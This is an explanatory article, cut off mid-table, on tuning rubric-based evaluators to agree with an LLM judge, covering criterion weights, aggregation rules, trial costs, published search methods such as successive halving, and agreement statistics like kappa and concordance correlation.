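# Tuning rubric-based evaluators to agree with an LLM judge by Bayesian optimisation

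## Rubric evaluators, LLM judges and the tuning problem

A rubric evaluator rates an output on several written criteria and combines the ratings into one score. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models, usually in a single overall verdict. Teams that build on language models often run both on the same outputs, and the scores often conflict. Tuning means changing the rubric evaluator's weights and other settings until its scores match the judge's as closely as possible. Bayesian optimisation is one way to find those settings. It fits a statistical model to past attempts and uses that model to choose the next one.

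### A support answer scored twice

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. A rubric evaluator scores each answer on three criteria: accuracy, completeness and tone. In this example, each criterion score is 0, 0.5 or 1. A criterion weight sets how much a criterion counts in the combined score. The aggregation is the rule that combines the criterion scores and weights into one number, most often a weighted sum. An LLM judge reads the same answers and gives each an overall score between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented.

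| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.7 |

Answer A states the refund deadline correctly, but it is curt and doesn't explain how to return the item. Answer B is friendly and thorough but gets the deadline partly wrong. With equal weights, the rubric evaluator ranks B first, while the judge ranks A first. A leads by 0.5 on accuracy and trails by 0.5 on each of the other criteria, so any weighting that gives accuracy more than half of the total weight makes the evaluator agree with the judge on this pair.

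Answer C equals A on accuracy and tone and beats it on completeness, so no choice of non-negative weights can put C below A. Yet the judge scores C lower, perhaps because it is long, and the rubric has no criterion for whatever lowered the score.

### Where the criterion scores and weights come from

The word "rubric" comes from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. The criteria should be independent of one another, and different evaluators should reach the same result on each one. Analytic rubrics score each quality separately, often on a graded scale. Atomic rubrics break quality down into yes-or-no items. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, much as an LLM judge does. The survey treats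 it as a forerunner of the other kinds.

Code can score some criteria, such as whether an answer stays under a word limit. People can score any of them, but slowly. In current systems a language model usually assigns the scores, and the choice of model can affect them greatly. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same 1,400 records of patent examinations with the same prompt and five-item checklist. On the item about using a legal framework appropriate to the statute, Sonnet passed 99.6% of the records and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.9%, before any weighting was applied.

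Autorubric, an open-source framework from the University of Pennsylvania (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), is a good example of how people build rubric evaluators now. Its criteria can be binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels, each with a value from 0 to 1) or nominal (unordered categories, also with values). The framework sends each criterion to the grading model in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not affect the others. It shuffles the order of answer options by default, requires a short explanation for every verdict, and lets the model answer that it cannot assess a criterion.

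Autorubric allows positive and negative weights. It multiplies each criterion score by its weight, adds the results, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and limits the final score to between 0 and 1. One sample rubric, for an essay on the Industrial Revolution, gives 30 points for causes, 30 for effects, 12 for structure and 8 for discussing Britain, and takes off 15 for errors. An essay that meets the first three criteria, omits Britain and contains errors would score (30 + 30 + 12 − 15) / 80, or about 0.71. If every weight is positive and the grading model assesses every criterion, the score is an ordinary weighted sum whose weights, after the division, add up to 1. By default, Autorubric drops any criterion the model cannot assess, so the remaining criteria count for more in that output's score.

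Rao and Callison-Burch also compared grading models on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. On the 80 test conversations, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label in 60.4% of decisions, GPT-5.4-nano in 51.0% and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 19.4%. Other settings, such as shuffling or worked examples in the prompt, changed these figures by a few points at most. These were single runs, but the gap between models is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

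*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing rubric-based evaluators typically give each of K criteria the weight 1/K. Some developers set weights by hand. For a grader of short factual answers, *Taming Variability* (2025) fixed the weights at 0.60 for correctness, 0.20 for faithfulness, 0.15 for completeness and 0.05 for clarity. Others ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, and derive weights from the replies. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports that, compared with equal weights, this improved accuracy by up to 5.79% at predicting which of two responses is preferred.

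Tuned weights can be hard to interpret because a small weight may mean that a criterion is unimportant, or only that its scores are unreliable. Pan and colleagues describe an anxious person asking for interview advice. The grading model wrongly credits a curt reply with an empathetic tone, so it wins by 4 points to 3 over the warm reply that people prefer. A lower weight on tone would reduce the effect of this error, even though tone is what mattered to the person asking.

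### The problem stated formally

Number the outputs $i = 1, \dots, n$ and the criteria $k = 1, \dots, K$. Output $i$ has criterion scores $c_{ik}$, and the rubric evaluator's score for it is

$$s_i(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, c_{ik}.$$

The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1, which leaves $K - 1$ of them free. Let $J_i$ be the score that the target judge gives to output $i$, where the target judge is the LLM judge whose scores the rubric evaluator has to match. The task is to choose the weights $w$, along with any other settings $\theta$, so as to maximise

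$$A\big(s(w, \theta),\, J\big).$$

Here $A$ is an agreement statistic, which measures how closely two sets of scores match. Kendall's tau and Cohen's kappa are common choices, and the weights that maximise one may not maximise the other. The settings $\theta$ include anything that changes the criterion scores or how they are combined, such as the prompt for the grading model. The search uses a tuning set of scored outputs, and the result is then measured on a held-out set that the search did not use.

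The target $J$ needs as exact a description as the rubric. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges under several designs. Changing only the rating scale shifted measured bias by up to 0.93 points when the judges rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. When they marked answers right or wrong, detailed prompts cut leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. The target is therefore a particular model with a particular prompt, scale and set of decoding options, and saying that a rubric was tuned "to GPT" is too vague to identify it. Weights fitted to one such configuration may be wrong for another.

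Answer C suggested that there may be a limit to how closely a rubric-based evaluator can agree with an LLM judge, and Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured one in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They had four LLM judges score responses on five criteria and give an overall verdict in the same reply, then regressed the verdict on the criterion scores. On average, about 55% of the variance in the verdicts remained unexplained. The figure was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and at least 87% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. Squared terms and interactions between criteria explained only a few percentage points more, so a more sophisticated way of combining the scores would not have produced close agreement. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) concludes that when the stated criteria explain little of the variance, no weighting of them can capture the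 judge's verdicts.

Later evidence is more encouraging. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected comparisons of response pairs on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and fitted a logistic regression to predict each judge's choice of winner from them. The predictions were right about 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy barely changed (0.820 against 0.822) when the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute comparisons with the majority view of 19 judges, which means the criterion scores used to tune a rubric need not come from the target judge. But 87 attributes make a far longer rubric than most teams would write, and picking a winner is easier than reproducing a score.

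### Reasons to match a judge

The obvious reason to replace an LLM judge with a rubric-based evaluator is cost. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o once per query to write a checklist of five to ten yes-or-no questions, which a small model then answers for every response. In large evaluations, this cost about 2% as much as having GPT-4o judge each response. With Gemma-2-2B as the small model, the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.965 with human preferences. This correlation measures agreement with people, not with GPT-4o. The saving depends on which model grades the criteria. An evaluator that makes a separate call for each of ten criteria, to a model as expensive as the judge, may well cost more than the judge.

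A rubric evaluator is also easier to inspect, because anyone can see, for example, how many points an answer lost on accuracy. However, weights fitted to a judge describe only its choices, and Cao and colleagues caution that they do not describe its internal computation.

The rubric and the LLM judge can also show opposite trends, with one showing quality rising and the other showing it falling. Tuning the rubric to match the judge will remove this conflict, but the conflict may be the only sign that one of them is wrong. If the judge has started to reward padding, for example, it will still do so after the rubric is tuned, but the scores will no longer reveal the problem.

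The most serious reason to tune against an LLM judge is a shortage of human labels. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe expert human graders as the gold standard, but expensive and slow. They found that the best single-rubric automated grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. A judge can label thousands of outputs overnight, which looks attractive when the alternative is a tuning set of fifty human ratings.

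Fitting weights may need fewer human labels than teams suppose, though. When Cao and colleagues refitted attribute weights to reference labels, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels on all three datasets. With 32 labels per dataset, refitting lowered accuracy for two of four judges. A team with a couple of hundred human ratings could therefore fit its rubric to them directly. Tuning to an LLM judge is easier to justify when a team has only about thirty.

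### Three tasks that look alike

Tuning a rubric to a judge is easily confused with two neighbouring tasks, partly because all of them end in an agreement figure.

Rubric-to-judge fitting, the problem stated above, uses no human labels. Judge-to-people fitting means choosing or adjusting an LLM judge so that it agrees with human raters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets a two-step test for this agreement. First, the judge's scores must correlate with the human consensus at 0.80 or higher. Then its average kappa with human raters must fall within one standard deviation of the kappa that human raters reach with each other, 0.801.

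Fitting a rubric to human scores does not use the judge's overall verdict. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had a language model apply a fixed checklist, then used 200 human-scored examples to map the checklist results onto the human scale. On one set of student essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the grading model, agreement with human scores on held-out essays was 0.71 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.56 for the best rival method, which had no such calibration step. Most published experiments with tuned weights also fit them to human scores, so their results may not hold for a rubric tuned to a judge.

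Regression can recover the weights that human graders give to rubric criteria when the graders follow the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch had exam answers from a college chemistry course, with teaching assistants' marks on each criterion and total scores, but no weights. Least-squares regression of the totals on the criteria gave weights very close to whole points and explained at least 98.5% of the variance on three of the four questions. It explained only 54% on the remaining question, where the graders had often marked on overall impression. They had given thirteen students full marks without ticking any of the criteria, and had manually adjusted many other totals.

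It is tempting to chain the tasks together: the rubric matches the judge, the judge matches people, so the rubric matches people. Correlation does not work like that. If the rubric evaluator correlates with the judge at $a$, and the judge with people at $b$, the correlation between the rubric evaluator and people can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}.$$

If both correlations are 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1; if both are 0.7, it starts just below zero. The true value depends on which part of the judge's behaviour the rubric evaluator reproduces. Some of the factors that affect the judge's scores also affect human ratings, while others are specific to the judge. The tuning objective rewards matching the judge on either kind, so it can copy the judge's biases into the rubric evaluator. A bias copied this way is an inherited bias.

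LLM judges' preferences can differ substantially from users'. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared users' votes with the verdicts of three LLM judges on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls and generated files, and their explanations emphasised validation and statistical support. If a rubric had one criterion for visual presentation and another for validation, tuning it to these judges would probably shift weight towards validation, while tuning it to the users would probably shift weight towards presentation. One might side with the judges here because more figures do not make an analysis sound, but that choice depends on what the score ought to measure, which agreement statistics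 cannot determine.

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they fitted one set of weights to LLM judges' choices and another to reference labels on the same data. The reference labels came from 17 sources, nine with human labels and the rest with labels from AI systems or benchmarks. For four judges, they measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when both point the same way, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. Across all 21 judges, the judges' verdicts agreed with the reference labels on 66.48% of held-out pairs, so a rubric that reproduced the judges perfectly would also have scored 66.48%. Weights fitted to the labels raised agreement to 71.97%.

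## Which settings can be tuned and what each trial costs

Each trial tests one combination of settings by measuring how well the rubric evaluator's scores agree with the target judge's. Settings that only change how the evaluator combines criterion scores can be tested with a little arithmetic on existing scores, but settings that change the criterion scores themselves require a language model to grade the tuning set again. The target judge's model, prompt and scale should stay fixed throughout, because changing them could raise agreement simply by making the target easier to match.

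### Settings that reuse stored scores

Once the grading model has scored every output on every criterion, a program can try thousands of weightings on the same scores. It can also change the aggregation rule. A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A weighted product, $\prod_k c_{ik}^{w_k}$, allows less compensation, and a zero on any criterion with a positive weight makes the total zero. Taking the minimum uses only the worst criterion score, without weights. A veto sets the total to zero when an output fails an essential criterion.

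The choice of rule can change how the three refund answers from the earlier example are ranked. The minimum gives all three 0.5, so it can't rank them. An equally weighted product gives 0.63 for A and 0.79 for B and C, the same order as the equally weighted sum. A veto on any answer with accuracy below 1 ranks B last, as the judge did, but C still ranks above A, as it did under every choice of weights.

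Cut-offs turn scores into labels such as pass and fail. Moving a cut-off changes any statistic that compares labels, but doesn't affect statistics that compare the rankings of the underlying scores. Normalisation puts the criteria on a common scale, so that a criterion scored from 0 to 100 doesn't outweigh one scored from 1 to 5. In a weighted sum, dividing a criterion's scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing its weight by that constant, so a search that varies both will test many evaluators twice.

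Pairwise comparisons have a similar setting. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, an open-source framework for running LLM judges, ask the judge to score both answers from 0 to 10 and convert the gap into a probability that answer B wins:

$$P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (s_B - s_A)}}.$$

With the paper's value of $\beta = 0.3$, a two-point lead gives a probability of 0.65. With $\beta = 1$ it would give 0.88, and calculating this doesn't require running the judge again.

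Once a judge's repeated scores have been collected, different ways of combining them can be tested without running the judge again. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ways of combining a judge's scores across paraphrases of one prompt. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, the average correlated with human scores at 0.55 and the most common score at 0.44. Accepting a score only when more than half of the paraphrases agreed on it gave 0.62, but this overstates the method's performance because it excludes outputs without such a majority. When the average was used for those outputs, the correlation was 0.51. Running all the paraphrases cost five times as much as running one.

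### Settings that need new model calls

Changing the grading model, its prompt, the rating scale or the temperature (how random the model's replies are) makes the stored scores obsolete. Taking more samples per score requires more calls, as does showing a pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. A team that stores five samples, or both orders, can later test fewer samples or a single order by ignoring some of the data.

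In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment and toxicity tests, changing the rating scale alone typically moved the average rating by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.11 for changing the model and 0.10 for changing the prompt. Much of the scale effect came from one scale, from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity. In their right-or-wrong marking task, lowering reasoning effort had no significant effect, so that setting is a good candidate for saving money.

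The same experiment gives a reason to search over settings jointly. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of ten models for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. A team that chose its model on one scale and then changed the scale could end up with one of the worst models for the new scale. There is also no agreed best scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a 0–5 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test that scale, but got smaller errors from the finer 0–1 and 0–100 scales than from their two seven-point scales.

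Temperature seems to matter less. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, agreement with people barely changed for Llama and Gemini between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. According to *CyclicJudge* (2026), temperature mainly affects the noise in a single model's scores, and on two benchmarks the systematic offsets between judge models were about 100 times as large as this noise. But if a grading model is harsher than the target judge by the same amount on every output, shifting its scores by a constant fixes this. The expensive trials are better used on differences that rescaling the stored scores can't remove.

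### A worked example

Suppose the tuning set has 500 outputs, the rubric has 8 criteria, and the team can run 100 trials. With one call per criterion, grading the whole set once takes 500 × 8 = 4,000 calls. Scoring the set with the target judge takes another 500 calls, but the team only has to do this once, whatever it tunes. Lushtaku and colleagues report prices between $0.25 and $4.16 per 1,000 judgements for current judge models. Those judgements compare two full answers, so grading one criterion of one answer may cost somewhat less.

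| What the 100 trials change | Grading calls | At $0.25 per 1,000 | At $4.16 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, cut-offs, normalisation, aggregation | 4,000 | $1 | $17 |
| Wording of one criterion | 53,500 | $13 | $223 |
| Model, prompt or scale for all criteria | 400,000 | $100 | $1,664 |
| The same, with five samples per score | 2,000,000 | $500 | $8,320 |

In the first row, all the calls happen before the search starts, and each trial takes about 4,000 multiplications. The trials in the second row are practical because the other seven criteria keep their stored scores.

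Time may be a tighter limit than money. In RAND's study, Dev and colleagues graded 47 essays with GPT-4.1 in 10 seconds. At that rate, a trial of 4,000 calls takes 14 minutes, and 100 trials run one after another take about a day. The trials can't all run at once, because the search uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

Grading all eight criteria in one call would divide the number of calls by eight, but the effect on accuracy seems to depend on the grading model. Dev and colleagues graded biology answers against a checklist, using either one call per answer or one call per checklist item. Separate calls cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error against expert scores from 0.263 to 0.155, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. GPT-4.1's error was 0.120 with one call per answer and 0.144 with separate calls, a difference within the noise for 48 answers.

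A sensible plan is to nest the search over weightings inside the search over prompts. Ten versions of the prompt need 40,000 calls, which cost $10 to $166. The team can then try any number of weightings on each version's stored scores, though ordinary regression on those scores may make the inner search unnecessary.

### Salinas and colleagues' search over 4,480 judges

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched the expensive settings systematically in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*. They tuned LLM judges to reproduce people's choices between two chatbot answers, but the costs and the method carry over to a rubric evaluator tuned to agree with an LLM judge.

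The search covered 4,480 configurations, formed by crossing 56 model settings with 80 prompts. The model settings combined seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, four temperatures, and the choice between judging the answers in one order and averaging the results from both orders. The prompts combined five output formats with four yes-or-no options: whether to include a worked example, ask for the judge's own answer, ask for an explanation, and use JSON (a structured text format). One output format asked for scores on five criteria, such as clarity and conciseness, and averaged them, which amounts to an equally weighted rubric in a single call.

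The search tested all 4,480 configurations on 400 pairs of answers, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 pairs, and then the best 400 of those on 3,548 pairs. This took 4.65 million judgements, compared with 15.9 million for testing every configuration on every pair. The method is called successive halving, although each cut here kept about a third of the candidates or slightly fewer.

The researchers ranked configurations on both accuracy and cost. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on one. The top group contained every configuration that no other dominated. The researchers then removed that group and repeated the step on the rest until all were ranked. A cheap judge with moderate accuracy could therefore rank alongside an expensive and accurate one.

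Unlike Bayesian optimisation, successive halving fits no surrogate model. It only eliminates configurations from a fixed initial list, so it suits choosing among models and prompts better than tuning continuous weights. In the worked example, it could test 100 prompts on 55 outputs each, then the best 33 on 167 outputs and the best 11 on all 500. That takes about 132,000 calls instead of 400,000. The first stage can easily eliminate a good prompt by chance, because an agreement rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 55 outputs.

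Salinas and colleagues put the cost of their search at about $2,100. They estimate that testing as many judges by the usual method, in which each judge scores the answers of 20 models to every question in a benchmark, would cost over $2 million. Most of this thousandfold saving comes from cheaper judgements, which cut the cost by a factor of about 64. The $2 million estimate assumes about 3 cents per judgement on the AlpacaEval benchmark, while the self-hosted open models used in the search cost about a twentieth of a cent. Making fewer judgements accounts for the remaining factor of about 15, to which early elimination contributes a factor of about 3.

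Changing the objective also reduced the number of judgements needed. The usual method ranks whole models by their average scores and computes Spearman's correlation with a human ranking. Salinas and colleagues instead measured item-level agreement, which is how often the judge and a person made the same choice on a single pair. With 6,500 judgements for each measure, item-level agreement separated a judge with 32 billion parameters (0.48 ± 0.006) from one with 72 billion (0.50 ± 0.006), but Spearman's correlation did not (0.90 ± 0.05 and 0.88 ± 0.07). Lushtaku and colleagues saw the same pattern with 2026 models. For one judge, the 95% interval was 0.29 to 0.92 for Spearman's correlation and 0.12 to 0.18 for Cohen's kappa on single comparisons.

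Those rank correlations are bound to be noisy because they compare rankings of only 20 or 26 models. A rank correlation computed over 500 separate outputs would be much steadier.

On 3,000 held-out pairs, the tuned judges did respectably:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 0.42 | none |
| Tuned, under 10 billion parameters | 0.45 | $0.21 |
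| Tuned, under 32 billion | 0.47 | $0.48 |
| Tuned, under 72 billion | 0.49 | $0.48 |
| Arena-Hard's prompt with GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | $1.20 |

Random guessing scores 0.33. The best tuned judge roughly matched the existing Arena-Hard design at 40% of the cost, and it beat a rule based only on length by 7 points. On another dataset, PandaLM's, the two larger judges scored 0.78 and 0.76, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4. In ranking 20 models, the medium judge had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, compared with 0.90 for Arena-Hard's GPT-4 judge. That difference is well within the error, but the GPT-4 judge cost about a hundred times as much.

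To see which settings mattered, the researchers counted how often each one appeared among the 100 best configurations in the first stage. The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the output format. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer worked best, ahead of the format with five criteria. Averaging over both answer orders helped, while higher temperatures hurt. A worked example helped large models but hurt small ones. Asking the judge for an explanation, or for its own answer to the question, reduced agreement. Using JSON made little difference.

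The researchers also checked whether selecting for agreement had favoured judges with a strong position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. Among the 400 finalists, judges that agreed more with people tended to change their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.789). The researchers did not test for a preference for long answers or a particular style, and they warn that their method may make such biases worse.

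These models are now old, and Salinas and colleagues expected that reasoning models might change the conclusions. Lushtaku and colleagues reused the winning design with newer models without repeating the search. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the tuned prompt and AlpacaEval's prompt both reached a kappa of 0.11. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the tuned prompt reached 0.17 at $0.47 per 1,000 judgements, and Arena-Hard's prompt reached 0.16 at $1.14. On this evidence, the old search still saves money but no longer noticeably improves agreement.

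### Searches over the wording of the rubric

Salinas and colleagues chose among 80 fixed prompts. Two searches from 2026 used a language model to write new wording during the search, and both tuned the wording to agree with human scores.

In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) divide a prompt into sections, some of which the user can lock. One model reads examples of good and bad results and writes a critique of each editable section. Another proposes rewrites, and the search keeps the few versions that score best. They tried this on HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers that people rated on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity. The objective was the Spearman correlation between model and human ratings, averaged over the five criteria. Across six grading models, the original handwritten rubric averaged 0.555 and the best search method averaged 0.674.

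Having a model generate several rewrites of the rubric in one step, without any critique, and keeping the best one did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. The average over six models was at most 0.546, even with 15 rewrites to choose from.

The 0.674 is probably too high, because it comes from the same 400 examples that the search used to choose between versions, and this task had no held-out set. Under one new rule, the grading model had to treat verbosity and language complexity as descriptions that must not lower the overall score. Under another, it had to name a specific, central error before giving a score of 3 rather than 4. But the objective included only the five criterion scores, so the search never directly tested its new rules for the overall score.

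*RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits a grading rubric one rule at a time. In each round, a language model proposes five edits. A small predictive model, similar to the surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation, estimates how many errors each edit would fix and how many new ones it would cause. The grading model then tests only the most promising edit. After five rounds on a set of student essays, GPT-5-mini's exact agreement with human scores on the test set rose from 18.2% to 46.7%, compared with 24.1% for the best competing method. On teachers' short answers, a competing method called GradeOpt did slightly better (82.9% against 81.2%).

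The essay result is less impressive beside a trivial baseline. People gave 954 of the 2,596 test essays a score of 3, so a grader that always answered 3 would agree with them 36.7% of the time, far more often than GPT-5-mini did with the original rubric. A grader that starts so far below this baseline is probably using the scale wrongly, and moving the cut-offs on its stored scores might have recovered part of the gain without regrading any essays. Pu and colleagues did not report that comparison. Their acceptance rule is also hard to reconcile with the results, because it requires strong evidence that an edit fixes at least 80% of the errors it targets, yet the selected edits fixed 16.2% on average.

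Prediction improved the choice of edits but did not reduce token use. Over 20 rounds, the full method used 8.32 million tokens, and a version that tested its candidates directly used 8.15 million. After five rounds, average agreement over three grading models was 40.2% with the predictive model and 27.3% without it. In one example from Pu and colleagues, an edit raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% after one earlier change to the rubric, but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% after a different one. Tuning the rules of a rubric separately and then combining the winners could therefore produce a worse rubric.

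Dev and colleagues' comparison of five grading methods gives reason to be cautious about elaborate tuning. In the simplest method, a model read the whole rubric and gave a score in one call. In another, a model split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an evolutionary search chose their weights. A third used DSPy, a library that automatically searches for better prompts. In the fourth, a model rewrote the rubric, and in the fifth, a model graded a checklist item by item. The researchers tested all five against expert scores, but they tuned the weights and the DSPy prompts on synthetic examples. GPT-4.1 wrote each example to match a target score, a second model confirmed the score, and a person checked the labels.

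The tuned weights had a higher average error than the single call with all five grading models on both datasets where the researchers tried them. On student essays, the tuned weights' error was 0.136 with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.134 for the single call, and 0.155 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.119. On HarmBench, which tests whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, their error was between 1.7 and 2.9 times the single call's. DSPy raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 0.119 to 0.333.

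Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned rubric overfit the synthetic data. With GPT-4.1 mini, its error was 0.090 in cross-validation on 85 synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real essays. A team that tunes to an LLM judge can avoid this problem, because the judge can label all the real outputs the team has.

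## Agreement statistics and what each one rewards

A search corrects only the differences that lower its agreement statistic. If a rubric evaluator scores every output exactly one point below the target judge, Pearson's correlation is already 1, so a search that maximises it won't correct the offset, even though exact agreement is zero. A constant offset doesn't change a ranking, but it can put outputs on the wrong side of a pass mark, so the choice of statistic depends on how the team will use the scores.

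### Statistics for numerical scores

Suppose the judge gives four outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the rubric evaluator gives the same outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Let $\bar s$ and $\bar J$ be the mean scores of the evaluator and the judge, $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_J^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{sJ}$ the covariance, all calculated by dividing by $n$. Three common statistics then differ mainly in the denominator:

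$$r = \frac{\sigma_{sJ}}{\sigma_s \sigma_J}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC} = \frac{2\sigma_{sJ}}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_J^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\sigma_{sJ}}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_J^2 + (\bar s - \bar J)^2}.$$

Adding a constant to the evaluator's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change Pearson's correlation $r$. The consistency form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) for two raters is also unaffected by an added constant, but it falls when one rater spreads the scores more widely than the other. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) falls with either an added constant or a difference in spread. In the example, the variances and the covariance are all 1.25 and the means differ by 1, so $r$ and the ICC are both 1 and the CCC is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71.

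The name "ICC" covers several statistics. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, lists six forms. Some apply to a single rater's scores and others to the average of several raters' scores, and some count a constant offset between raters as disagreement. The single-rater form that counts the offset, known as absolute agreement, gives 0.77 here. On large samples it is very close to Lin's coefficient.

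Quadratic weighted kappa is the usual choice for whole-number ratings. It compares the average squared difference between the two raters' scores with the average after pairing every evaluator score with every judge score:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - J_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_j (s_i - J_j)^2}.$$

In the example, the two averages are 1 and 3.5, which again gives 0.71. The values match because the closed form that Vaughn and Justice (2015) derived in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* is the same expression as Lin's.

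Vaughn and Justice also found the weights that maximise weighted kappa when the score is a weighted sum, with no rounding or limits on the weights. They are the least-squares regression weights multiplied by a constant. If the regression's predictions correlate with the judge's scores at 0.8, their standard deviation is only 80% as large, and the constant scales them up until the two standard deviations match. Weighted kappa then equals Pearson's correlation. A search over such weights for the highest Pearson correlation or weighted kappa will therefore rank outputs exactly as ordinary regression does. Rounding scores, requiring non-negative weights or using a different aggregation rule can make the rankings differ.

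Krippendorff's alpha divides the raters' actual disagreement by the amount that chance alone would produce, then subtracts the result from 1. It handles missing scores and any number of raters, and the user chooses how to measure the distance between scores. With squared differences, alpha is 0.71 in the example. For unordered categories, two raters and no missing labels, alpha only approximately equals Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as equivalent. They differ because alpha pools the raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, while kappa keeps them separate. If the five scores in the example are treated as unordered categories, alpha is −0.12 and kappa is −0.23.

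Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, and Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of outputs. Both stay the same under any transformation that preserves order, and both are less sensitive to outliers than Pearson's. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to test machine-translation metrics, gives an example in which adding one extreme point to noisy scores produced a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

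Mean absolute error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i - J_i|$, is in the units of the scale, so a result like "one point off on average" is easy to understand. It needs a baseline, though, because a constant answer can have a low error. If the judge gives a 4 to 70% of outputs and a 3 or 5 to the rest, an evaluator that always answers 4 has an error of only 0.3 points.

| Statistic | Value in the example | Changes to the evaluator's scores that never affect it |
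|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1 | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
| Spearman, Kendall's tau-b, pairwise accuracy with ties | 1 | Anything that preserves order and ties |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 | Adding a constant |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | None |
| Lin's concordance, quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | None |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 | None |
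| Exact agreement | 0 | None |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | None |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point | None |

### Pass and fail verdicts

Exact agreement, $P_o$, is the share of outputs that receive the same label from both raters. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement $P_e$ that would arise if the two raters kept their label frequencies but labelled independently:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_c\, q_c.$$

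Here $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of outputs to which the evaluator and the judge give label $c$. In the four-output example, the only labels both raters use are 2, 3 and 4, each for a quarter of the outputs, so $P_e$ is 3/16 and kappa is −0.23. Kappa penalises a score one point off as much as a score four points off, which makes it a poor fit for graded scales. This matters when most disagreements are small, as they were when Gemini-3-Flash graded Rao and Callison-Burch's synthetic conversations. On the four ordinal criteria, it matched the reference label exactly in 38–58% of cases and came within one step in 85–93%.

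Now suppose both raters issue pass or fail verdicts on 100 outputs and agree on 90 of them.

| | Almost all pass | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 45 |
| Both fail | 0 | 45 |
| Only the judge passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the evaluator passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
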